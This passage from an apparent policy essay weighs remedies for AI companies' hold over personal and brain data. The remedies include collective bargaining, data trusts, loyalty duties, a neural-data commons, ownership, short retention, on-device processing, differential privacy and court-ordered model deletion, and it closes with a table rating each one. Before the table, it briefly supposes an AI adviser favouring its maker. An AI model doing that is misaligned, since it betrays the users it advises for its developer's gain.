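A group that negotiated for everyone could refuse any price below 10 per person. If the data were worth 5 per person to the company, there would be no sale, and each person would avoid the loss of 8 that she suffered when people sold separately. If the data were worth 12 per person, the two sides could agree on a price between 10 and 12, and each member would gain up to 2.

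But the group would need nearly everyone to join. If 1% of a hundred million users sold their data, the company would still have a million people to learn from, and the other 99 million could do little to stop it from training a general model. They would have more bargaining power over data about rare illnesses, new conversations and the events of their own lives, which the company could not get from other people. American antitrust law exempts labour unions, but it might treat customers who set a joint price as a cartel.

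Acemoglu and co-authors suggest that an intermediary could also transform people's data before they share them, so that the data reveal less about others who have not agreed to share theirs. This would reduce the externality without a boycott, but the intermediary would need access to a great deal of data to know how different people's data are related.

### Trusts and duties of loyalty

In a data trust, members give a trustee control over the rights to their data, and the trustee must act in their interest. A trustee might let OpenAI use a member's questions about her medication to improve its medical advice but forbid it to use them for advertising. Members don't have to read privacy policies themselves, and a trustee with a million members can credibly threaten to withdraw their data. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the EU's Data Governance Act already requires certain data intermediaries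 to act in the best interests of the people concerned.

A trust creates a new concentration of power if it stores the data itself. Its managers could misuse the records, and a thief could steal them all at once. A trust that manages only permissions and leaves the data with the company avoids much of this danger, but it has to rely on the company to obey those permissions.

The law professor Jack Balkin proposes treating the companies as information fiduciaries, who would owe users confidentiality, care and loyalty, as a doctor or lawyer does. Loyalty would rule out offering the woman an overpriced loan because her messages showed she was upset. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company cannot serve its users loyally while its directors also owe duties to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. One answer is that directors must already obey the law when they pursue profit,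 so a clear legal duty to users would take priority. That answer works better for a specific ban than for a vague duty of loyalty, which a company could interpret in its own favor.

### A commons for brain recordings

A commons would make recordings a shared resource that the people recorded help to govern. The Open Knowledge Foundation wants patient communities to have more ways to govern neural data for public benefit. Hanley and colleagues prefer stewardship to ownership, which is consistent with this approach. In a commons, patients might, for example, give access to teams that restore speech but refuse it to advertisers.

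A commons of brain recordings would help small developers most where data are scarcer than computing power, as in speech decoding. But a large company could combine the shared recordings with its private ones and keep its lead. The commons' managers could prevent this by admitting only developers who contribute their own recordings, but that would give more developers access to more people's brain data and increase the risk of exposure.

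### Owning one's data

Individual ownership of data seems the simplest remedy, but economists disagree about how well it would work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers who own their data weigh their privacy against the price and sell to several firms, which comes close to the best outcome for society. Acemoglu and colleagues are much less optimistic because their model includes what one person's data reveal about others. Ownership would give each person a legal right to refuse to sell, but in their model that right is nearly worthless because other people's sales have already revealed much of the same information.

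How well ownership works depends on the kind of data. A woman's right to refuse to share her data protects her plan to leave her husband, but it does little to hide opinions that others can guess without that data.

Allowing sales also affects rich and poor differently, because someone who is behind on her rent may sell records that a wealthier person would keep. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) warns that treating neural data as property could make it normal for people to have to hand over their data to get a job, insurance or a service. A right that people could not sell would protect poorer people better in those cases, just as a minimum wage protects workers who would otherwise have to accept less.

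The legal scholar Katharina Pistor proposes co-ownership, in which the people whose data make up a large collection would own it together and the company would manage it as their agent. They could then claim a share of what the company earns from the general model, which people selling their data individually cannot easily do. Co-ownership would spread money more than control unless the owners could also vote on how the company used the collection.

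### Forgetting

Deleting data automatically reduces what a thief, a court or a new owner can find. If people reveal new facts about their lives at a steady rate, a company that deletes every conversation after 30 days holds only about 4% of what it would hold if it kept them for two years. Deletion would also narrow the gap between what the company has on record and what its customers remember.

Deleting old chats does much less to hide a person's basic traits. A company that kept only the last month of chats could probably still guess many of those traits, because a few dozen messages can reveal a lot. Deleting the chats is also not enough if the company keeps the memories it compiled from them, and a court can order a company to stop deleting chats, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

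California's Delete Act lets residents use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. Brokers are companies that trade in data about people who are not their customers, so the law does not cover conversations that OpenAI or Google collected directly from their own users.

If the woman runs an open-weight model on her own laptop and it sends nothing back, no company has a record of her conversation to delete. On-device processing removes several dangers, but her husband could still open the laptop and the police could seize it. She may also get worse answers, because the strongest models run only in data centres.

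These measures have little effect on general models. A company can even train one without collecting anyone's chats. In federated learning, each phone adjusts a copy of the model using the messages stored on it and sends back only the adjustments. By combining these, the company still learns how people in general respond.

Differential privacy has a similar effect. A training method is differentially private if including one person's data multiplies the probability of any possible result by at most *e*^ε, where ε is a small number that the company chooses. With ε = 0.1, a person's data can make any particular model at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer learns almost nothing about them from the model. But since the model barely depends on any one person's data, they cannot weaken it by leaving.

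Regulators do have one measure that applies to trained models, which is to order a company to delete them. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models that it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 it imposed a similar penalty on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children. Both cases involved products that were small compared with a leading chatbot. The penalty doesn't apply to a company that trained its model lawfully, and if a model's weights are public, copies will remain on other people's computers after the company deletes its own.

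### Which routes each measure closes

The ratings in the table below are judgements based on how each measure works, because nobody has compared the effects experimentally. They assume that authorities enforce the rules. "Prices and pay" includes lock-in, and "political control" means the use of data to manage officials, staff and opponents. None of the measures would stop an AI adviser from favouring its maker. Preventing that requires safeguards on the AI systems themselves.

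| Measure | Prices and pay | Persuasion | Secrets and threats | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural data laws | Little so far | Little so far | Little so far | Little so far |
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions | Partly, at work | No | No | Slightly, for government staff |
| Pricing laws like Maryland's | Partly, for food | No | No | No |
| Broad rules on use | Largely | Partly | Little against thieves | Only while courts work |
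| Blocking mergers and separating data | Partly | Slightly | Partly | Partly |
| Portable memory | Largely, for lock-in | No | No; adds a holder | No |
| Compulsory sharing | Partly, through competition | Mixed; adds rival persuaders | Makes it worse | Partly, by weakening one holder |
| Collective bargaining | Largely, if nearly everyone joins | Little | Partly | Slightly |
| Trusts and duties of loyalty | Partly | Partly | Partly, but not against thieves | Little |
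| Brain commons | Little so far | Little so far | May make it worse | Little so far |
| Individual property rights | Little | No | Partly, for people who refuse to sell | Little |
| Short retention | Little | Little | Largely | Partly, by removing old files |
| On-device processing | Largely, for its users | Little | Largely, for its users | Partly |
| Destroying trained models | Partly | Partly | No | Little |
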